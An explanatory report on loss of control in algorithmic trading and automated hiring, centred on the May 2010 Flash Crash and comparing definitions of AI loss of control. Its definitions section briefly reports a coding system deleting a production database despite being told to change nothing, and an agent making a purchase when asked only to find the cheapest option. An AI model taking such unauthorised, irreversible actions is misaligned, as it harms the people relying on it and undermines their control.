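# Unpredictability and loss of control in algorithmic trading and automated hiring

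## What unpredictability, model error and loss of control mean in trading and hiring

Algorithmic trading is the use of software to choose, time and place orders in financial markets. Automated hiring is the use of software to sort, score or reject job applicants. Both are now common, largely because they let firms make decisions faster or in greater numbers than people can. No trader can place a thousand orders a second, and three recruiters cannot read ten thousand resumes in a week. In exchange for this speed or volume, firms give up the chance to review each decision before it takes effect.

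Unpredictability, loss of control and software mistakes are different problems, though people tend to use the first two terms interchangeably when an automated trading or hiring system does damage. Three definitions help to tell them apart. The *operator* is the firm that runs an automated system and is accountable for it, such as a trading firm or an employer. The *vendor* is the firm that builds a system and supplies it to operators. The *specification* is what the operator set the system to do, including its limits.

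### The path of an order

An order starts with a signal, a calculation that uses prices, volumes, news or a fund's need for cash to produce an instruction to buy or sell. A portfolio manager at a pension fund may look at the signal and decide whether to trade, while a high-frequency firm sends it straight to the next program. Because liquidity (how much one can buy or sell at once without moving the price much) is limited, a firm gives a large order to an execution algorithm. This program splits the order into small ones and sends them to market by a set rule.

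One common rule ties the pace of selling to market volume. Suppose a fund wants to sell one million shares and sets the algorithm to sell, each minute, a tenth of the number traded in the minute before. If the market trades 50,000 shares a minute, the algorithm sells 5,000 a minute and finishes in 200 minutes. If volume jumps to 500,000, the algorithm sells 50,000 a minute with the same setting and finishes in 20 minutes, which leaves the trader much less time to watch the sale than expected. Volume also tends to jump when markets are under stress, and a rule of this kind played a part in the crash of May 2010.

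Each small order then goes through pre-trade checks at the firm or its broker, where software compares it with a maximum size, the last traded price and the firm's credit limit. Some checks reject an order outright, while others show a warning that a trader can dismiss. An order that passes reaches the exchange within milliseconds or less, and the exchange's matching engine pairs it with a waiting order on the other side. From then on, a counterparty has a claim to the trade. The firm cannot cancel the trade on its own, but the exchange may cancel plainly mistaken trades under its own rules.

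A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light on a screen. In that time, a program that sends 1,000 orders a second has sent 250. If staff spend five minutes discussing whether something is wrong, it sends 300,000. Firms therefore install a kill switch, which cancels a trading system's open orders and blocks new ones but does not undo trades already made. Deciding to use the switch takes longer than the second or two needed to press it, because it also abandons any hedge the system has only partly built.

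### The path of an application

When an applicant uploads a resume, a parser extracts the name, employers, dates, degrees and skills into separate fields. A two-column layout or text inside an image can cause errors, and if the parser misses the applicant's most recent job, the applicant looks unemployed. Knock-out questions about a work permit or a licence usually come next. A screening tool then scores the remaining applications. Screening tools are software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants before or instead of human review. Some count matches with the job advertisement, others use a statistical model trained on past hiring decisions, and newer ones ask a language model to rate the resume against the advertisement. The employer sets a cut-off, either a minimum score or a fixed number of applications, and recruiters read only the applications that make the cut-off.

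In hiring, the employer has time to correct an error but often lacks the information to notice it. A vacancy stays open for weeks, and the employer can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list until it fills the post. But a recruiter might read only the top 50 of 1,000 applications. If the parser garbled 20 good ones, those 20 sit among the 950 that nobody opens, and the recruiter's screen looks normal. The employer later finds out how the people it hired turned out, but never how the others would have done. The applicants seldom learn their score or the reason for it. Staff on a trading desk, by contrast, see profit and loss change by the second but have almost no time to act.

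The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude and vary from firm to firm.

| Point on the path | What a person can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Trading: setting rules and limits | Choose the pace, price limits and maximum order size | Hours to months |
| Trading: entering a large order | Check the amount, heed a warning | Seconds to minutes |
| Trading: execution algorithm at work | Slow, pause or cancel the remainder | Minutes to hours, less when volume jumps |
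| Trading: one small order on its way to the exchange | Nothing | Milliseconds or less |
| Trading: system running wild | Press the kill switch | Seconds to press, often minutes to decide |
| Trading: after the trades | Ask the exchange to cancel, or sell out at a loss | Minutes to hours |
| Hiring: choosing and configuring the tool | Test it, set the cut-off | Weeks to months |
| Hiring: after scoring | Read a sample from below the cut-off | Days, or none if rejections go out automatically |
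| Hiring: before the employer fills the post | Reopen an application | Days to weeks |
| Hiring: afterwards | Audit the tool, correct it for the next vacancy | Months to years |

### Three failures that people run together

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress also merges them. Its definition of loss of control includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, one that subverts its shutdown mechanism, and one that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Each of these can occur without the other two, and each has a different remedy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote the bill in a study of the term "loss of control" for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour.

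An outcome can be unforeseen even when the software does what it was set to do and a person is in control throughout. For example, a fund is selling shares in a company when a rival announces a takeover bid that nobody predicted, and the price rises by a third. The execution algorithm keeps selling at its set rate until the trader pauses it.

*Model error* is an output that breaks the specification and that the operator can detect and correct by ordinary means. For example, an employer's parser might be set to extract employment dates but drop them from two-column resumes. Such errors can be entirely predictable. If the employer has tested the parser, it may know the failure rate in advance, say two resumes in a hundred, and have a clerk type in the missing dates.

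Loss of control means that nobody can stop or correct a system in time. For example, three funds may have standing instructions to sell a holding if its price falls below 90, 88 and 85 respectively. The first sale pushes the price to 87, which triggers the second sale, which triggers the third. Every program follows its specification, and an analyst who could see all the instructions could have forecast the slide. But no fund can halt it, because cancelling its own sale does not stop the others. Harm that arises from several systems together, although each follows its specification, is called *interaction failure*, and engineers who investigate it may not find a faulty component.

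### Single outcomes and their range

Unpredictability has a mild form, in which the operator cannot forecast a single outcome, and a severe form, in which it cannot even give the likely range. A dice game has only the mild form. Suppose a casino takes bets of 1 euro on one die. The player loses the euro on any number from one to five and wins 4 euros on a six. Nobody can forecast the next roll. Yet the casino's expected gain per bet is easy to work out:

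(5/6 × 1) − (1/6 × 4) = 1/6 of a euro.

Over 6,000 separate rolls, the casino gains 1,000 euros on average without having to forecast any of them, with a standard deviation of about 144 euros. In roughly 95 out of 100 such runs, it ends between 710 and 1,290 euros ahead.

Weather forecasting is closer to trading and hiring than dice are, because forecasters have to estimate the distribution of outcomes from experience, whereas a casino can work it out from the shape of a die. A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and derives the chance of rain largely from the share of runs that produce it. With a forecast of 30 per cent, it may or may not rain tomorrow, but anyone can check the forecaster by collecting the days with that forecast and counting whether rain fell on about 30 in every 100. An employer can similarly measure how much a screening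 tool's scores vary by running the same resume through it many times. The variation is still a nuisance, and unfair to applicants near the cut-off, but the employer then knows its range.

Estimates from past data are reliable only while the world keeps behaving as it did when the data were recorded. This is a serious weakness for trading firms because the orders they place based on their forecasts move the prices they are trying to predict, and other firms' programs then react to those prices.

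The dice game also shows what happens when outcomes stop being independent. If all 6,000 players bet on the same roll, the casino's expected gain is still 1,000 euros, but it now either gains 6,000 or, one time in six, loses 24,000. Something similar can happen to an applicant who applies to five employers. If they all use copies of one vendor's screening tool, she may have only one chance instead of the five that unrelated tools would give her, because the copies are likely to make the same mistake about her each time. Mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*, and an operator can't detect them by testing only its own system.

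### How definitions of loss of control differ

The widest of the prominent definitions of loss of control is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for companies that build the largest AI models. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no minimum for the damage or for how long the inability must last. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that, read literally, this would include things that have already happened. In two such cases, users could not reliably direct the system. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought the cheapest option when told only to find it.

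Stix and colleagues nevertheless reject the literal reading. The Code lists loss of control among its "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A wiped database does not meet those requirements. This is a persuasive account of what the drafters intended. But the requirements come from elsewhere in the Code, and the phrase about directing, modifying and shutting down still describes well what an operator needs to be able to do with a system of any size.

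The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, has used a much stricter definition of loss of control from the start. Its 2025 edition, which Stix and colleagues quote, required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research goals, keeps that condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the old wording left unclear whether a very difficult recovery counted, and under the new wording it does.

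More important for trading and hiring, the definition covers only general-purpose AI systems, which excludes most execution algorithms and many resume scorers. It also requires that the systems be outside *anyone's* control, so it excludes a trading program that its own firm cannot stop but the exchange can disconnect. The 2026 edition covers today's unwanted outputs in a separate chapter on reliability. Its chapter on loss of control concentrates on the active kind, in which a system undermines oversight, rather than the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. An employer whose recruiters no longer look at applicants below the cut-off is much closer to the passive kind.

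*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the 2026 definition because it limits "loss of control" to catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different level of urgency than incidents such as a deleted database.

Other researchers prefer a scale to a line. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the implications of AI progress and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these 12 on two axes. *Severity* stands for how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* for how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the result they derived three degrees:

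- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain at low cost.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- *Strict loss of control*: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. The other four fall here.

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event at $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes the scale as approximate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has another graded scale, where level 5 means that control mechanisms are fundamentally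 compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

Stix and colleagues infer from their plot that the term does not properly apply to events below the $1.4 billion line, and so not to any AI incident up to the time of their study in November 2025. This inference is weaker than the scale itself. Their 12 scenarios run from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage and come from literature chosen because it discusses future AI, which was unlikely to include small accidents. Stix and colleagues also used estimated economic damage for both axes, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of the graph. They think this matters little for the scenarios they plotted, but it would matter a good deal for trading and hiring, where severe harm can be brief and milder harm can persist. A market crash can be enormous and over within the hour, while a faulty screening tool may do modest harm to each applicant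 for years before anyone notices.

Under the strictest definitions, none of the seven cases in the following sections is a loss of control. Most involve no general-purpose AI, and those that do took place in simulated markets. In every real case, somebody either regained control or could have done so without unacceptable losses. The crash of May 2010 comes closest in size, since for some minutes it wiped far more than $1.4 billion off the value of shares, but most of the fall reversed the same afternoon.

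### The working definition

From here on, this report uses *loss of control* more broadly, to mean a state in which the operator cannot direct, correct or stop the system in time to prevent the harm. This definition keeps roughly the same three abilities as the EU Code, but it depends on whether the operator can act in time rather than on whether it can ever regain control. A trading firm that recovers command of its program after the losses have ruined it has regained control in the International AI Safety Report's sense, but too late to help the firm. The same is true of an employer that corrects its hiring tool a year after the vacancy closed.

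Safety engineering supports a definition of this kind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades. In this method, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, uses sensors to observe a process and actuators to keep it within safety constraints. Control is lost when the controller fails to keep the process within those constraints. This can happen without a catastrophe or a clever machine, and Barrett and colleagues stress that a hazard can arise even when every component behaves exactly as intended. However, their framework covers only a simple arrangement with one controller. They leave systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later work, so the framework does not yet cover stock markets,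 which have no single controller.

Older industries also use "loss of control" in a modest sense. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a vehicle rotates away from the path its driver intended. They decline to apply these meanings to AI because future AI systems, unlike a skidding car, might themselves cause the loss of control. That is a reasonable objection for the scenarios they have in mind, but an execution algorithm is more like the car. Some researchers would go further than the working definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them.

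Stix and colleagues warn that using the term "loss of control" loosely invites false alarms. If "in time" were the only test, every bad trade that fills in a millisecond would be a loss of control, since nobody could have stopped it. Control exercised in advance should therefore count too. A price limit that a trader sets in the morning still controls an order sent at noon, and a cap on order size limits the loss from a faulty signal. One bad trade within such limits is a model error. Loss of control begins when the harm keeps growing beyond what the limits were meant to allow and the operator cannot stop it.

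### Three questions for every case

A fair judgment of whether the operator could have forecast the outcome or its range considers only what the operator could have known before the system acted, from tests, past runs and published experience. Almost any accident looks foreseeable in hindsight. For a screening tool, repeated runs and statistical tests may answer the question. For a trading program, the answer also depends on what other firms' programs were likely to do, which the operator can usually only guess.

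**Did the system follow its specification?** Investigators can often settle this by comparing the logs with the settings. This is harder when the specification did not accurately capture what the operator wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this fault as "goal misspecification". For example, a hiring tool set to find people who resemble an employer's successful staff will also reproduce any prejudice that shaped who those staff were. The tool has followed its specification, so the fault lies in what the employer asked for.

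**Could the operator detect the harm and stop or correct the system in time?** Three delays count here: the time until someone notices, the time to decide what to do, and the time until the remedy takes effect. Their sum has to be shorter than the time the harm needs to run its course:

detection + decision + remedy < time until the harm is done.

A trading desk may notice a fault within a second, argue for five minutes and press the switch in two seconds, but that is too late if the money was gone after three minutes. An employer may need only a day to decide and a day to rescore the applications, but if only an annual audit reveals the fault, the posts will have gone to other people months earlier. If the operator can't catch and correct a fault in time, the operator has lost control, whatever the answers to the first two questions. If the system broke its specification but the operator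 could catch and correct the fault in time, it was a model error.

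## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped by 5 to 6 per cent within about five minutes, though no news in that time could explain the fall. They recovered most of the loss in the next twenty minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that $1 trillion in market value had briefly disappeared.

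The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Their staffs' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is still the standard account of the afternoon, although researchers with more detailed data have since questioned parts of it.

### The afternoon, minute by minute

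Investors were uneasy that day because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:00 p.m. in New York the Dow was down 161 points, or about 1.5 per cent, according to the SEC, and by 2:30 it was down about 2.5 per cent. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

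At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The regulators' report did not name the company, but *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary, quotes a New York Times article in which officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Barclays Capital, the vendor, had supplied the execution algorithm, and Waddell & Reed, the operator, chose the settings. The algorithm was to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

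The company had carried out a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months. That time it entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took price and time into account as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of the trading records of every E-mini account, reports that traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-minis a day over the three preceding days, or some 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the same 9 per cent setting would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes. The sale finished in 20 minutes because the market was trading about seven times as fast.

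High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. These are firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and seldom hold a position for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and at the same time sold shares, or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the selling to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, competing with the algorithm for the same few buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

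From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and resold contracts mostly among themselves. They traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in these 15 seconds. The value of orders waiting to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange's software does this automatically when a chain of stop orders (orders that take effect once the price reaches a set level) would move the price too far. Kirilenko and colleagues put the limit for the E-mini at 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then found a new starting price by auction, as it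 does every morning. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, used programs designed to pause when prices moved extremely, and these programs now paused. Their staff had to decide whether the data were faulty, whether the exchanges would later cancel some of the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed quoting at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes an account in which shares in the consulting firm Accenture went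 from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50.

By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 2:40 level. This covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. An investor who had sold Accenture for a cent got the shares back, but a sale at a loss of 15 per cent stood.

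### How selling can feed on volume

The algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. This is usually reasonable, because volume is high when many investors want to trade. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, and an algorithm that counts trades cannot distinguish between the two cases.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, and the algorithm sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. Each contract that it sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Volume in any minute is then

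volume now = 10,000 + *m* × 0.09 × volume one minute ago.

In the first minute the algorithm sells 900 contracts. If each goes straight to a buyer who keeps it (*m* = 1), volume rises to 10,900 and the algorithm sells 981 in the next minute. If each changes hands 15 times, volume rises to 23,500 and the algorithm sells 2,115.

| Minute | Contracts sold, *m* = 1 | Contracts sold, *m* = 5 | Contracts sold, *m* = 15 |
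|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

The selling levels off when *m* is 1 or 5, but when *m* is 15 it keeps accelerating until the order is complete or someone intervenes. The threshold is where *m* × 0.09 equals 1, at about 11 changes of hands. The algorithm's settings are the same in every column, and the operator cannot set *m*, which depends on how other firms' programs behave that day.

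In the real market, fast traders do not pass contracts on indefinitely. The algorithm also based its sales on the previous minute of trading, so much of its response to the burst of trading at 2:45 probably came after the pause, when prices were already rising. The feedback helps to explain why the sale sped up so much between 2:32 and 2:45, but it explains the last 15 seconds of the fall less well, because the algorithm did not have time to react fully.

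### What caused the crash

CFTC and SEC staff regard the large sale as the trigger, and their figures give this some support. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of more than 80,000 E-minis, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 contracts without a lasting buyer. The algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, so without it the buyers could have bought everything on offer. This comparison is rough, because some buyers presumably came forward only after the price had fallen.

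But the algorithm had sold less than half of its order when the price reached its lowest point. It sold the other 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier pace, and the price rose throughout. Heavy selling alone can't have made the market collapse. The number of buyers made the difference, with hardly any at 2:45 and plenty at 2:50.

Pengelly reported in *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* that the staff's account was controversial from the start. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the fund's algorithm never sent orders that could execute immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not push the price down. This appears to be wrong. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's own trading data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

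Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues sorted over 15,000 accounts by how they had traded on the three days before the crash. Among the accounts that traded a lot but never held many contracts, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Over those three days and 6 May, this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund was selling 75,000, so these firms could have absorbed only a small part of the sale, and their past behaviour gave no reason to expect more.

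The researchers then tested whether the high-frequency traders had behaved unusually during the fall. For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it. This relationship changed during the crash for the slower market makers, but they found no significant change for the high-frequency traders. The test therefore gave no sign that the fast programs malfunctioned or went into some kind of panic mode. However, the fall covers only about 800 seconds of data, so the test could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

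High-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour can still do harm. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34 per cent of the sales that took up waiting buy orders. In the last 100 contracts before a fall in price, their share was 55 per cent. They often took the last bids at the better price, which left slower sellers with the next price down. On a normal day new buyers soon replace those bids, but on 6 May few did. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash "but contributed to it". In the published version, they avoid drawing causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other. That caution seems right, because their data are consistent with fast traders having amplified the fall but cannot show how far prices would have fallen without them.

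Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, attribute the crash to a breakdown of arbitrage. Normally, a fund that sells E-minis in Chicago can draw on buyers of shares in New York, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares. If the arbitrageurs stop, the fund has only the buyers in Chicago. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they write that prices on different trading venues diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

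Evidence that arbitrage continued through much of the fall counts against this explanation. The E-mini and SPY both fell by about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44, as one would expect if the markets were still connected, and trading firms told the regulators that they were buying E-minis and selling shares at the time. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that a group of traders that includes arbitrageurs took up most of the contracts that had no lasting buyer. It is still plausible that arbitrage broke down in the last seconds, which would explain why the bids disappeared so suddenly. But the breakdown could also have been a result of the crash, since arbitrage becomes risky when prices change before both halves of a trade are complete. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

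In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash. He had placed large orders to sell E-minis at prices somewhat above the market, with no intention of letting them trade. This practice, called spoofing, was meant to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, which established that the orders were deceptive but left open whether they caused the crash.

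Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao with a millisecond-level record of the E-mini order book (the list of waiting orders). In the hour before the crash, the book contained far more sell orders than buy orders, but only at prices well away from the market, which fits the charge. They then checked on several sample days whether such distant imbalances came before price falls, and found little or no relationship. Where there was one, the effect was minuscule. They consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. They can't rule it out entirely, because some firm's algorithm may have stopped buying in response to those distant orders, and nobody outside these firms knows what data their algorithms used.

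The regulators' explanation is the strongest of the four, provided the thin market is given as much weight as the large sale. Aldrich and colleagues came to a similar view. They also built a simulation in which a large sale in a nervous market produces a flash crash, and the risk of another depends on the ratio of fast traders that use up liquidity to slower investors. The simulation shows that the explanation is sufficient, but they acknowledge that others might be too.

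### How common such events are

Nothing as large has since happened to the whole US stock market in so few minutes, but smaller cases are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and co-authors (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted each time a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or about 14 per trading day, including upward spikes as well as crashes.

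Johnson and his co-authors interpret these jumps as the result of programs interacting, since people can't react that quickly. The speed shows that no person took part while the price was moving, but not that programs were reacting to each other. One large order that uses up the waiting orders at ten successive prices leaves the same pattern, and price data alone do not identify who traded.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) used data from the Nasdaq exchange that separated high-frequency traders from everyone else. It found little evidence that these traders caused extreme price moves. On average they traded against such moves and so supplied liquidity. This held for extreme moves in a single share, but when several shares moved sharply at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. On 6 May nearly all shares moved at once,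 and according to the regulators, high-frequency traders in the stock market were net sellers, like most other participants.

This pattern makes the danger hard to see in advance. A firm that studies a thousand sharp moves in single shares will correctly conclude that fast traders usually help. But its records may include none of the rare cases that matter most, in which many shares fall together.

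Other markets have had similar episodes. US government bonds had a "flash rally", a sudden jump in price, in October 2014, and the British pound had a flash crash in October 2016. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) identified 66 falls of more than 3 per cent within five minutes in one widely traded Bitcoin future between June 2020 and December 2024. The price regained at least half of the loss in only 43 of them, or nine to ten a year.

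### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

The largest recent example of automated selling that triggers more automated selling came on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within a day, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The true figure may be higher, because some exchanges report only some of their forced closures.

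Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders buy them largely with borrowed money. A trader who deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin futures loses $900 if Bitcoin falls 9 per cent. Before the deposit runs out, the exchange's software sells the position at whatever price it can get. The sale lowers the price a little, which may use up the next trader's deposit.

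In 2010 one fund's algorithm sold faster because volume was rising, whereas in the 2025 crypto crash falling prices made the exchanges' own programs sell for many traders at once. The 2025 crash also followed real news, and Bitcoin regained only part of its loss by the next day. The crypto exchanges had no shared mechanism to pause all trading together. When some exchanges ran short of money to cover the losses, they closed profitable positions too. A trader who had bet on a fall to protect other holdings could therefore lose that protection during the crash, even though the trader's own program had worked as intended.

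Pham and colleagues offer some evidence on the role of leverage, the use of borrowed money to take larger positions. In their simulated Bitcoin market, 17.6 per cent of runs crash, and they estimate that a moderate reduction in leverage would lower this to 13.6 per cent. But they calculate leverage from how quickly the price moves and accelerates, not from what traders owe, so the result is better evidence about violent price moves than about debt. They also limit their causal claims to the simulator.

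### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. US exchanges already had one for the whole market in 2010, but it required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow, which was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not provide for a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

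Regulators have since tightened the rules. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 per cent, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Exchanges also introduced price bands for single shares, known as "limit up-limit down", which prevent trades too far above or below a share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent each way, so a share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

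Price bands prevent trades like the most absurd ones of 2010, because a stub quote at one cent is always far outside the band. It is harder to establish whether pauses also calm a market. The fall ended at the five-second pause in the E-mini, which suggests that the pause worked, but Aldrich and colleagues offer another explanation. During the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed later and later, so traders saw old prices mixed with current ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Buyers may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers describe this idea as preliminary, and the pause may itself have helped the data to catch up.

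The two kinds of pause on 6 May had opposite effects. The exchange paused trading for everyone, which gave buyers time to return. The market makers' programs paused only their own trading, while orders to sell kept arriving. Each firm was sensibly limiting its own losses, but together they removed the bids that everyone else relied on. Limits and kill switches that protect a firm therefore don't necessarily protect the market.

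Later trading pauses have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds in the United States, and many of the funds became harder to price because some of the shares they held were not trading. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and ended it for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. On that day and again on 7 January, the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming, probably because investors hurried to sell while they still could. The authorities suspended the rule on 8 January. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen et al., 2024) shows with a mathematical model how the threshold itself can make prices more volatile and raise the chance of reaching it.

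The US circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on 16 March the S&P 500 still closed 12 per cent lower. Investors had good reasons to sell that month, and a 15-minute halt did not change them. Pauses seem most useful in cases like 2010, when prices fall because buyers are briefly absent rather than because investors have decided that shares are worth less.

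### The three questions

Waddell & Reed could have expected a rule tied to volume to sell quickly that day. Its staff could see that the market was nervous and that fewer buyers were waiting than in the morning, and they knew from the earlier sale that selling 75,000 contracts could take more than five hours. They couldn't forecast how far the price would fall, because that depended on how many contracts the fast traders would hold and when the market makers' programs would pause, and each firm kept those settings private. The fund therefore faced the severe form of unpredictability, in which an operator can't give even a likely range. It could still have set a lowest acceptable price, which requires no forecast, at the risk of leaving part of its shares unhedged.

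The crash was an interaction failure, and nobody has found a faulty component whose repair would have prevented it. The algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of recent volume regardless of price or time, and as far as anyone has shown, it did so. The fast traders' programs traded as they had on the days before, the market makers' programs paused at their set thresholds, and the stub quotes were there because the rules required a quote.

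Whether anyone could have stopped the crash in time depends on when they acted. The fund could have cancelled the rest of its order at any point. If a trader there had noticed the fall a minute after it began at 2:41 and taken two minutes to decide, the fund would have stopped selling at 2:44, with the price already down by 2 or 3 per cent. That might have spared the market the worst seconds, but nobody can rerun the afternoon with every firm's program in place to find out. By 2:45:13, no trading firm could have stopped the fall alone. The remaining 15 seconds were too short for a discussion, and a firm that cancelled its own orders would not have stopped the others. Under the working definition, the trading firms had by then lost control, even though each could still switch off its own program. The exchange still had control, because it alone could halt all trading in the E-mini at once.

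## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Knight Capital and Citigroup each did damage with their own unwanted orders, and each could have ended it by cancelling them. Their failures were therefore simpler than the market fall of May 2010, which no trading firm could have ended by switching off its own program. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop and lost more than $460 million, while Citigroup took about 14 minutes and lost $48 million.

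### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. The fullest account of what went wrong is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

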